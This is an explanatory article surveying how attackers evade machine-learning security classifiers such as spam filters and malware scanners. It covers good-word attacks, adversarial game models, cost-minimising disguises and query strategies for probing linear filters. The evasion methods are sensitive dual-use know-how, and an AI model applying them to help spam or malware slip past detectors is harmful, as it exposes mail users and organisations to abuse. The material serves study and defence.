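# How attackers evade machine-learning classifiers in security

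## Security classifiers and what it means to evade one

A security classifier is a program that labels an input (an email, a program file, a web page, a network connection, a payment) as harmful or harmless, using a rule that a learning algorithm fitted to past examples. Spam filters, malware scanners, intrusion detectors and fraud systems contain such classifiers, usually alongside hand-written rules and lists of known threats. An *evasion attack* changes a harmful input so that an already trained classifier labels it harmless, without changing the classifier itself.

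### One email and one program file

To classify an email that offers to refinance the reader's mortgage, a spam filter first breaks it into tokens (words and word-like fragments) and records which ones occur. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used every token in the subject or body of messages from Hotmail users, added facts from the message headers, and dropped whatever occurred fewer than ten times in the training messages. That left just under 290,000 features, so each email became a list of that many numbers, nearly all of them zero. The set of all such lists is the *feature space*, and the emails themselves, which a person has to be able to read, make up the *problem space*.

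Next comes the score. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter at the time, adds up one number per feature:

$$\text{score}(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each term in the sum is a weight, positive for a feature that is more common in spam and negative for one that is more common in legitimate mail. Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays did much to popularise these filters, reported spam probabilities of 0.9612 for "refinance", 0.9862 for "lenders" and 0.9995 for "mortgage" in *So Far, So Good* (2003). Converted to weights (the natural logarithm of p/(1−p)), these are 3.2, 4.3 and 7.6. If spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal numbers and every other word is neutral, the email scores 15.1.

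The filter then compares the score with a threshold. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) describes an early naive Bayes filter that labelled a message as spam only if its probability of being spam was above 0.999, which corresponds to a score of 6.9. The mortgage email scores 8.2 above that threshold, and this distance is its *gap*. The filter therefore labels the email as spam, and the mail system deletes it or moves it to a junk folder.

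The sender can evade the filter by adding words that lower the email's score. A word that is nineteen times as common in the recipient's legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of about −2.9. Adding three such words at the bottom of the email lowers the score to 6.2, below the threshold, and the recipient can still read the mortgage offer. (This is a worked example; Graham's own filter combined its probabilities somewhat differently.) The *attack cost* is the effort, money or effectiveness the sender gives up by making the change.

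A program file goes through the same stages with different features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 3.2 million files from late 2023 to the end of 2024, along with the code that turns each file into 2,568 numbers without running it. Some of the numbers describe the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and how random the bytes look. Others count matches against 76 text patterns, such as web addresses, or give values from fields in the headers that Windows reads before it runs a program. Further features describe the digital signature, including whether the certificate is self-signed, and another 88 cover the warnings that a file-reading library gives when a file is malformed.

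The scorer in their benchmark is an ensemble of decision trees built over 500 rounds of training. Each tree produces a value, and the score is the sum of those values. A scanner built on such a model would block or quarantine files that score above the threshold. Some products add a middle band for uncertain cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes these cases to human analysts.

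### Two kinds of error and one fixed rate

A *false negative* is a harmful input that the detector labels harmless, and a *false positive* is a harmless input that it labels harmful. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Fawcett argues that in spam filtering, a false negative is a slight irritation, while a false positive can destroy an important message without a trace. He cites the technology chief of a mail-filtering company, who says that a filter defeats its purpose if users have to search the junk folder for lost mail.

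Harmful inputs are also rare in many settings, so small false-positive rates matter a great deal. The tree ensemble of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48% of malicious files when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If a company used it to scan a million files a day, a thousand of them malicious, it would catch 945 malicious files but also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate the company would get about a thousand false alarms a day, but the stricter threshold would also let more malware through.

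Accuracy, the share of correct labels, does not show any of this. On that company's files, a program that labelled everything harmless would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy also changes with the mix of inputs, even when the filter stays the same. Fawcett reproduces one user's records in which the share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Researchers therefore set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate and report the *detection rate* (one minus the false-negative rate) at that threshold.

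Published choices of the fixed false-positive rate differ widely. Lowd and Meek used 10%, which they conceded may sound excessive and attributed partly to users mislabelling their own mail. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) measured a naive Bayes filter at 99.80% detection and 0.06% false positives on his own mail. Those false positives were four messages out of 6,658, and one more would have raised the rate by a quarter, so measuring such low rates reliably requires a very large test set.

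Even a well-measured detection rate describes only the inputs in the test set, and nobody had altered the EMBER2024 test files to evade that classifier. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected in a second scan at least a month later. On these files, mixed with harmless ones, their classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (a summary score on which 1 is perfect) was 0.57, compared with 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data. This measure tends to fall as harmful files get rarer, which should have put the smaller group at a disadvantage, so the initially undetected files really are harder to detect. All of them are false negatives of the antivirus products, but probably only some are evasion attacks, since a scanner can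 also miss a file just because it is new.

### The kinds of model

Naive Bayes estimates each weight by counting how often a feature occurs in harmful and in harmless training examples. It is called "naive" because it assumes that features occur independently within each class. This assumption is false for words like "refinance" and "mortgage", which often appear together, but Graham still reported a filtering rate above 99.7%.

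Linear models, including naive Bayes, give each feature a weight and compare the sum with a threshold. Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy filter, sets all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. It produced 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes on their Hotmail messages at the same false-positive rate.

A support vector machine chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. In its simplest form, it is another linear model. It can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, to score an input by comparing it with selected training examples. The boundary can then curve through feature space.

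A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on features (is the file larger than a set size? is the certificate self-signed?) that ends in a value. A tree ensemble adds or averages the values from many trees, often hundreds. Its score changes in jumps, so a small change to one feature may not affect it at all.

All of these are *classical classifiers*, which need a list of features that somebody has designed. A *deep network* passes its input through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them so that the network forms its own internal features. It can start from raw bytes, characters or pixels, although engineers also feed designed features to deep networks.

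Malware detection uses both families of model. Joyce and colleagues describe antivirus products as mixtures of file signatures, heuristics and machine learning, but don't say which models vendors prefer. Researchers usually use tree ensembles as the benchmark. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, still uses a boosted-tree model trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER. When Anderson and Roth (2018) released the first *EMBER*, their untuned trees outperformed a recently published deep network that worked on whole files, but that result is eight years old and doesn't cover newer networks.

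NIST's cases give a partial view of the other fields. The commercial phishing detector combines several models that analyse different aspects of a page's image. In network security, Palo Alto Networks has reported evasion of a deep-learning detector for traffic between malware and its controllers, and of a second detector for the throwaway domain names that such malware generates. For email, researchers evaded Proofpoint's protection system using a model they had trained themselves. For fraud, NIST mentions face recognition in identity checks for benefit claims and cites attacks on financial models that use tabular data. NIST doesn't break down which models banks or mail providers run, and most of the product cases are undated, so they show that these products use machine learning but provide little evidence about market share.

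### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In a *poisoning attack*, the adversary tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. NIST distinguishes poisoning, which happens while the model is learning, from evasion, which happens once it is in use. The two are easy to confuse in spam filtering because many filters keep learning from the mail they receive, and in the mid-2000s the industry used "Bayesian poisoning" for both.

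Graham-Cumming's own experiment was poisoning in the strict sense, because it changed the filter's weights rather than the ordinary spams, the reverse of the mortgage example. His filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He fed it spam messages whose bodies each contained a single random eight-letter word, which filled the database with unique "spam words" and so lowered the estimated probability of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered, and he called the attack impractical.

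Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, perhaps by submitting inputs, called *queries*, and noting the labels. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. It also recognises cases in between, such as an attacker who knows which features the detector uses but not the weights. Such an attacker can train a *surrogate model* to stand in for the target and hope that an input that evades the surrogate also evades the target, in which case the attack is said to *transfer*.

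Even a "black-box" attacker knows at least what the detector is for and needs some idea of which changes could affect it, as Biggio and Roli (2018) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field. Their example is a malware detector that runs programs and records their behavior. Adding code that never executes will not affect its decision, however many queries the attacker makes.

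### Evasion before deep learning

Spammers began trying to evade classifiers before researchers studied the problem. In January 2003 Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the learning spam filter POPFile, gave a talk on the tricks spammers had begun to use against such filters. That August Graham described spam padded with random dictionary words or with chunks of books and news articles. He thought the padding was nearly useless, since most random words were neutral to his filter and the borrowed prose did not resemble his own mail. Disguised spellings made spam easier to detect. "V1agra" had a higher spam probability (0.9998) than "Viagra" (0.9848) because no legitimate correspondent writes it.

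The dispute over whether padding spam with extra words worked was then as much commercial as technical. Graham-Cumming observed that the companies calling Bayesian filters vulnerable sold other kinds of filter, and that those denying it sold Bayesian ones. In his own 2004 test, 0.04% of the spams padded with random words got through. That same year, Wittel and Wu needed only 50 common English words to get a spam past the SpamBayes filter, but their attack failed against CRM114. Critics objected that their test emails lacked most of the header information such filters rely on.

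Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) introduced the first formal model in *Adversarial Classification*. They treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary with its own costs, and assumed that each side knew the other's parameters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and asked what an attacker could find out about it. In a companion paper, they measured how many "good words" a spammer had to add to get typical spam past trained filters. Barreno and colleagues (2006) divided attacks on learning systems into those at training time (poisoning) and those at test time (evasion).

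Most of these early attacks targeted linear filters, and some researchers hoped that curved decision boundaries would be safer. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues evaded kernel machines and neural networks by using the gradient to find the direction in feature space that lowers the score fastest. Szegedy and colleagues independently found that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a deep network misidentify the object in it, and called such pictures *adversarial examples*. Their paper circulated in December 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014, so histories give both years.

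Much later work dates the field from the image result, but Biggio and Roli date it from 2004, with work on spam. NIST goes back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. That paper concerns learning from maliciously corrupted training examples, so it is a precursor to work on poisoning rather than evasion. For evasion, 2004 seems right, because security researchers had a formal model of the problem and had measured attacks nine years before the image result.

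Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a label. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception to come out of that work is that an adversarial example must be a minimal change. A spammer has no reason to stop just below the spam threshold if adding ten more words is just as easy and would put the message well below it.

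## What changes when someone profits from an error

A classifier's detection rate on a test set predicts its detection rate in use only if later harmful inputs resemble the harmful test inputs in kind and proportion. Anyone who profits from false negatives has a reason to send more of whatever the classifier misses, which breaks that condition.

### Why a high detection rate does not limit the damage

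Suppose a filter catches 99% of a spammer's attempts, and the spammer makes 100 of them. If every attempt has the same chance and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one malicious file gets through is above 99%. An intruder who needs to get only one such file into a company's network can therefore beat a detector with excellent test results by trying repeatedly.

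Real attempts are not independent. If a spammer sends 100 identical messages, the filter will usually give them all the same label, so the chance that any get through is about 1%, and if one does, the rest usually do too. Spam does come in batches like this. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes senders who engineer templates for whole campaigns to get as many messages as possible past the filters. Attempts also depend on one another when a spammer rewords the message after each block. This can improve the odds with every try, and then the 63% chance calculated for independent attempts is too low.

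Most of the damage comes after the first success, because the spammer can reuse the version that worked and share it with others. If one of the first 100 messages gets through and 10,000 copies follow it through, the filter has caught 99 of 10,100 messages, or about 1%. The filter has not changed, and it would still catch 99% of messages in the original test.

Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as new products and new slang. Researchers call this *concept drift*. It can make a filter less accurate, and some learning algorithms adjust to it. Dalvi and colleagues argue that these algorithms don't solve the adversarial problem, since they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. Spammers change their mail in response to the classifier when they look for messages it mislabels.

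They also trained a naive Bayes filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list and tested it on a different collection, in which the legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. But a simulated spammer who could add words got every spam message past a filter trained and tested on the linguistics list. Drift clearly did less damage than the spammer here, though one pair of collections can't show that drift is usually mild.

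The usual response to both is to retrain on recent examples. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) calls this a weak solution to evasion, because attackers adapt quickly and retraining requires people to label many new examples.

### The cheapest evasion

An attacker starts with an input $x$, the version they would send if there were no classifier. Their problem is to find the cheapest change that flips the label, and then to decide whether it is worth making:

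$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}\; c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{harmless}$$

$$\text{send } x^* \text{ if } c(x,x^*)<V,\ \text{otherwise leave } x \text{ alone}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $c$ is the attack cost, and $V$ is how much more the attacker earns from a harmful input that gets through than from one that doesn't. A defender therefore only needs to raise the cost of the cheapest evasion above $V$, even if evasion remains possible.

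Some changes fool the classifier but ruin the attack. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the example of a spammer who sends a genuine call for papers from an academic journal. Few filters would stop it, but it wouldn't sell the spammer's product. For this reason they and others criticise *minimax* models, which assume an adversary who only wants to cause the defender as much loss as possible. Such models can lead a defender to guard against attacks that no one would profit from.

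Much of the research measures the attacker's cost as the distance between the original feature list and the changed one. This is convenient, but Li and Vorobeychik point out that it is often wrong because it ignores substitutes. Replacing "cheap" with either "inexpensive" or "phonology" changes two features, so a plain distance gives both swaps the same cost, although only the first preserves the sales pitch. They propose a cost function that assigns a lower cost to swaps between equivalent features.

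The related field of *strategic classification* studies people who change the information they give to an algorithmic decision system. Its standard model is nearly the same. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes a version in which each person weighs the label they would receive against the cost of changing their features. This cost is usually measured as a distance that accounts for the features' variances and correlations.

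### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues call the two players in their game Classifier and Adversary. Write + for harmful and − for harmless, and let $U(a,b)$ be the payoff when Classifier gives the label $a$ to an input whose true class is $b$. Adversary chooses a rule $A$ that turns each harmful input $x$ into $A(x)$ and leaves harmless inputs alone. The expected payoffs are

$$U_A=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\big[U_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big]$$

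$$U_C=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\Big[U_C(C(A(x)),y)-\sum_i V_i\Big]$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of each input before any tampering, $W$ is the total cost of the changes, and $V_i$ is what Classifier pays to measure feature $i$. Measuring the words in an email costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments did not test that last term. It would matter more in counter-terrorism, where a measurement may need staff and expensive equipment.

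The payoffs are not mirror images, since a spammer gains nothing from a false positive.

The filter is a naive Bayes model, and its score is the log-odds that a message is spam. The threshold follows from Classifier's payoffs, because the filter should label a message as spam only when doing so has the higher expected payoff:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}>\log\frac{U_C(-,-)-U_C(+,-)}{U_C(+,+)-U_C(-,+)}$$

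Dalvi and colleagues gave their spam classifier 1 point for every correct label, −1 for a missed spam and, in the mildest of three settings, −10 for a false positive. With these scores, the classifier should label an email as spam only when the log-odds of spam exceed log(11/2), or 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. If a false positive scores −1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 6.2, or 99.8%.

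Adversary has to close the gap between the score and this threshold. Let $w_{iv}$ be the cost of changing feature $i$ to the value $v$, let $g_{iv}$ be the amount by which that change lowers the score, and let $\delta_{iv}$ be 1 if Adversary makes the change and 0 if not. The cheapest disguise is the solution of an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

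$$\min\sum_{i,v}w_{iv}\,\delta_{iv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}g_{iv}\,\delta_{iv}\ge\text{gap}(x),\quad\sum_v\delta_{iv}\le 1,\quad\delta_{iv}\in\{0,1\}$$

The first constraint requires the changes to close the gap, and the second prevents a feature from taking two values at once.

Suppose a spam message scores 3.0 above the filter's threshold. The spammer can add any of four words, which lower the score by 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and cost 1 each. The two strongest words lower it by only 2.5, but adding the third brings the total to 3.3, so the message gets through at a cost of 3. The spammer profits from disguising the message only if its delivery is worth more than 3.

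The same paper gives a shortcut that avoids some of this arithmetic. No word here lowers the score by more than 1.5 per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 3.0 must cost at least 2. If a delivery is worth less than 2, the spammer can give up on the message without looking for the best combination.

When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the strongest words first, but that rule can fail when costs differ. Suppose the spammer must lower the score by 2.0. A long word lowers it by 1.8 at a cost of 3, and two short words lower it by 1.0 each at a cost of 2 apiece. The long word lowers the score most per unit of cost, but the spammer would still have to add a short word, for a total cost of 5. Using the two short words instead costs 4.

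This is a form of the *knapsack problem*, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. The spammer has the reverse task of reaching a required total with the least effort. Dalvi and colleagues note that the knapsack problem reduces to theirs, so finding the disguise that takes the least effort is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

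In practice this gives a filter almost no protection. If the spammer rounds the scores to a fixed step, dynamic programming, a standard method, can find the smallest change that closes each smaller gap and build up to the full one. The running time grows with the number of steps in the gap and the number of possible changes, and the spammer can get any precision by using finer steps. In the experiments, finding a disguise took under 5 milliseconds per email when all words counted equally toward the size of the change, and about half a second when longer words counted more.

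### A filter that expects the disguise

Classifier's reply uses the fact that it can work out Adversary's calculation too. Legitimate mail is unchanged, so only one quantity in the filter needs correcting, the probability that a spammer would send a given message $x'$. After tampering, this is the total probability of all the originals that a spammer would turn into $x'$:

$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +)$$

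In the worked case, the disguised message scores 0.3 below the threshold, so an ordinary filter delivers it. The adversary-aware filter removes words from the message and checks whether adding them back would be the easiest way to disguise what remains. It finds the original spam this way, adds that message's probability to the total, and may then label the disguised version as spam.

Checking every original message the spammer could have disguised would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a message is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that original in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The filter can therefore begin by undoing one change at a time. In the experiments, undoing single changes was enough to classify messages well.

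They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, the linguistics-list collection, which contains 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Each delivered spam was worth 20 to the simulated spammer. Added words and synonym swaps cost 1 each, which allowed up to 20 of them. In a third version each added character cost 0.1, which allowed up to 200. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

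| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words at equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swap words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter undid almost all the damage from added words, but it still missed 34% of the spam when words were swapped for synonyms, compared with 20% for naive Bayes on untouched mail. Naive Bayes wrongly flagged two legitimate messages in each test, while the adversary-aware filter flagged one in the synonym test and none in the others.

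These results are close to a best case for the defender. The filter was designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs, budget and method, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed.

The formula for $P_A$ also shows how much the filter's reply depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. Suppose the worked example arrives undisguised, 3.0 above the old threshold, and the filter's settings put the value of a delivery at 20. A rational spammer would have spent 3 on added words, so according to the model no spammer sends this message as it stands. Its spam probability becomes zero, and the filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues mention that this helps some legitimate messages that look like spam get through, but it also lets through spam from lazy spammers who didn't disguise it.

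A spammer can also evade the filter by adding more words than necessary. The filter treats a message as disguised spam only if undoing one of the changes would push its score back above the threshold. If the spammer adds enough words to lower the score further below the threshold than any single word can account for, the filter finds no possible original and keeps the naive Bayes classification of the message as harmless. Dalvi and colleagues list adversaries who act suboptimally, and several adversaries at once, among the problems they left for future work.

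### Why repeated play did not settle

The paper also simulated both sides repeatedly adapting to each other. In each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's labels and computed the cheapest disguise against that model. The filter then adapted as before. Over more than a dozen rounds of the add-words version, the adversary-aware filter always did better than plain naive Bayes, but its average payoff kept alternating between two values.

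The words that spammers added to their messages caused the oscillation. Suppose "phonology" is rare in spam, so the model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail and the spammer adds it to every message. The word becomes common in spam, the next model stops treating it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer switches to other words. Once "phonology" has disappeared from spam, the following model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to it.

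The cycle would end at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists when each possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open and doubted that anyone could compute an equilibrium. Even ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 possible messages, and a classifier can label each one either way, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible classifiers.

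### Adversaries who respond to the new classifier

Later researchers objected that the game stops too early. The single-round analysis ends after the spammer attacks the original naive Bayes filter and the filter adapts. Even in the repeated version, the spammer optimises against the previous round's filter. Li and Vorobeychik describe the method as the first two steps of a longer exchange, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues raise much the same objection.

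One remedy is to model attacker and defender as players in a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first while anticipating the other's best response. In the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary moves first. The defender has already chosen which features to monitor and what type of classifier to use, and refits the classifier after seeing the attack. The adversary expects this and picks the change that will still be profitable after the refit.

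One example is a detector that flags a computer as infected if it sends too many emails in a day. Malware can avoid the detector by sending almost none, but then it earns almost nothing. The defender can lower the limit, but a limit that is too low flags too many ordinary users. The two sides may reach an equilibrium in which the attacker has no reason to change its volume and the defender can't profitably lower the limit. If the detector still misses too much malware at that point, adjusting the limit again won't help, and the defender needs a new feature, such as the sequence of system calls a program makes.

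Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also simulated how costly a change must be to deter the adversary. They used a single feature that averaged 5 for good objects and 1 for bad ones. Before the adversary acted, the best classifier had an error rate of only 0.22%. The adversary then lost a fixed amount of profit for each unit it shifted a bad object. When shifts were free or cheap, a significant share of bad objects got past even a perfectly refitted classifier. The adversary's gain fell close to zero once each unit cost a fifth of the original profit. At that price, moving an average bad object to the average for good ones would cost four-fifths of the profit. Raising the cost further eventually made little difference.

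A lender could use such a result to decide which claims to check. Asking for proof of home ownership, for instance, makes it harder for loan applicants to lie about owning a home.

Other models let the defender lead. Li and Vorobeychik choose the classifier's parameters $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ell\big(f_w(O(w,x_i)),+1\big)+\delta\lVert w\rVert_p^p$$

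where $y_i$ is −1 for harmless inputs and +1 for harmful ones, $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong or uncertain score, and the last term discourages large weights. $O(w,x_i)$ is the input that an attacker who starts from $x_i$ would send against the classifier with parameters $w$. This answers the objection directly, because the attack now depends on the classifier that the defender is about to deploy rather than on the one it replaces. The price is a much harder computation, since every candidate classifier requires a new solution to the attacker's problem. Li and Vorobeychik solve it exactly only for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features.

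An attacker may have several responses that serve it equally well but harm the defender by different amounts. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) has the defender plan for the most harmful one. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) lets the defender decline to assign either label. Used optimally, this option never leaves the defender worse off, and it can deter manipulation by making a favourable label harder to obtain.

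Whether the attacker or the defender moves first probably depends on the timescale. A vendor who releases a malware scanner moves first, because attackers can study the scanner before they act. A mail provider that adjusts its filter whenever a new campaign appears is closer to moving second.

### Equilibria and hidden thresholds

In equilibrium models, the attacker and defender each choose without seeing the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, identified conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium even though one side's gain does not equal the other's loss. Uniqueness matters because, with several equilibria, a defender could prepare for one while the attacker plays another. Brückner and colleagues later derived versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine that find the unique equilibrium, and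 tested them on email spam.

These models select a single classifier. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio conclude that the defender should usually choose at random between several. In most cases neither side can settle on one move, because an attacker who knows a fixed threshold will stay just below it, and a defender can block an attacker who always behaves the same way.

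In one game-theoretic model, an attacker earns a reward $R(v)$ from an attack $v$ and loses $c_d$ if it is detected. The defender ranks attacks by reward and draws a random threshold on that ranking, so more rewarding attacks are more likely to be detected. At equilibrium, the extra risk cancels the extra reward. For example, if one attack earns 6, another earns 4 and a detected attacker loses 10, the first attack must be 20 percentage points more likely to be detected, which leaves the attacker no reason to prefer it.

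The attacker, for their part, copies normal users, though only in the behaviours that pay best. For any behaviour that the defender flags some of the time, the attacker's frequency $\alpha_v$ satisfies

$$p\,\alpha_v\,c_d=(1-p)\,P_N(v)\,c_{fa}$$

where $p$ is the share of users who are attackers, $P_N(v)$ is how often normal users show the behaviour, and $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm. The left side is what the defender gains by flagging the behaviour, and the right side is the loss from false alarms. Because they are equal, more flagging would not help the defender.

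Dritsoula and colleagues state that this model assumes the attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as when a malicious app earns money before the store removes it. The model doesn't fit spam filtering, because a message in the junk folder earns nothing.

Choosing between the leader-follower and simultaneous versions may matter less than it seems. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models a game in which the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces, and argues that the simultaneous version makes sense when the attacker lacks perfect information about the defence. But in that game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is the one that limits its worst-case loss, whether both sides move at once or the defender moves first.

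### When neither side knows the other's payoffs

All of this requires numbers that a real defender rarely has. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything about the other. They conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, replace the single guess about the spammer with a range of possibilities. Their filter draws many versions of the spammer, each with its own payoffs and beliefs about the filter, and works out which disguise each version would choose. The probability of a disguise is the share of versions that choose it. With full information about the spammer, this probability could only be 0 or 1.

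They tested the method on three email collections against a spammer who could add at most two words. Naive Bayes missed all the spam in both Ling-Spam and a collection of Enron mail. Their filter missed 5.7% of the spam in Ling-Spam, with a false-positive rate of about 4%, and 30.5% in the Enron mail, with a false-positive rate of 13.2%. These are large improvements over naive Bayes under attack, but the false-positive rate on the Enron mail is too high for practical use.

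In a separate test, they made the spammer's beliefs differ from those the filter assumed. When the difference was small, the full-information method did about as well as theirs. As the difference grew, the full-information method got worse, while theirs stayed above 87% accuracy. This supports planning for a range of opponents, but the filter was still built for the right kind of change, and the beliefs it assumed were centred on the right values.

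Even a range of costs can go out of date. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) object that models of strategic behaviour treat the cost of manipulation as fixed, when in practice it depends on the classifier's earlier decisions. They propose planning over two stages, so that the defender accounts for how the current rule will affect later costs. For example, a spam filter rule that pushes spammers to build a tool for rewording messages may stop a good deal of spam at first, but once they have the tool, each further disguise takes very little effort.

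## How an attacker learns about a classifier by querying it

A spammer rarely knows a filter's weights, but may be able to open an account the filter protects, send test messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many tests a spammer needs to find a disguise that changes the message little. For linear filters, they proved that the number grows only moderately with the number of features. In their experiments, though, a single spam message could require hundreds of thousands of tests.

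### One good input is enough

The attacker in this problem starts with an input that the classifier blocks, an input that it accepts, and a cost function, which measures how much worse each input is than the one the attacker would ideally send. Each query reveals whether the classifier blocks or accepts one input. The attacker succeeds by finding an accepted input whose cost is at most $k$ times the lowest cost of any accepted input, for some fixed $k$. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features $n$ and in the length of a written description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. With polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, doubling the number of features multiplies the number of queries by a fixed factor. With exponential growth, such as $2^n$, even 100 features would require too many queries to be feasible.

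Finding a message that gets past the classifier and still serves the spammer well is easier than copying the classifier. A copy has to agree with the original on nearly all inputs, including the many that no spammer would ever send, but the spammer needs only one suitable message. In the extreme case where every accepted message would serve the spammer equally well, no queries are needed, because the spammer can send a message already known to be accepted.

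Finding a low-cost input that the classifier accepts can be hard. Suppose a classifier has $n$ yes-or-no features and accepts only two inputs. If the attacker knows the higher-cost one, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching up to $2^n$ combinations. Any guarantee must therefore apply to particular types of classifier and cost.

### Measuring the weights of a linear model

Suppose a linear classifier's features can have any numerical value, and each unit of change to feature $i$ carries a penalty of $a_i$. The attacker starts with the blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted input. Eventually the label flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight. Finding this feature takes at most $n$ queries.

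The attacker then adjusts this feature by repeated halving until the input is accepted but almost exactly at the threshold, and moves it one more unit into the accepted side. Next, the attacker measures how far each of the other features has to change from there to flip the label back, since a feature that needs a smaller change has a larger weight.

Suppose the classifier's decision flips when feature A alone changes by 1, B alone by 0.25, or C alone by 2. Their weights are then in the ratio 1 : 4 : 0.5. If a unit of change takes 1 unit of effort for A, 8 for B and 0.2 for C, a unit of effort moves the score by relative amounts of 1, 0.5 and 2.5. C is therefore the best feature to change, even though it has the smallest weight.

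The evasion that takes the least effort changes only feature C, because effort moves the score furthest when spent on C. So the attacker goes back to the ideal input and changes C until the classifier accepts it. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$, this finds an input that takes at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum effort. Halving the allowed error adds only about one query to each measurement. The proof assumes that a feature can change as far as necessary, which is often false of real objects, since a file, for example, can't have a negative size.

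### Yes-or-no features

A word is either in an email or not, so the attacker can't move a message right up to the threshold and measure each word's effect from there. Adding a word that lowers the score by 0.4 flips the label only if the message was less than 0.4 above the threshold, and there may be no such message.

Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given yes-or-no feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. In their proof, the threshold and the weights of all the other features are whole numbers, while the feature in question has a weight between 0 and 1. That feature can change the label only if some of the other weights add up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether such a set of weights exists is the *subset sum* problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

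To find a disguise that changes few words, the attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam, the message the attacker most wants to send. The attacker first undoes any change that isn't needed to get the message through, then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one. The attacker repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

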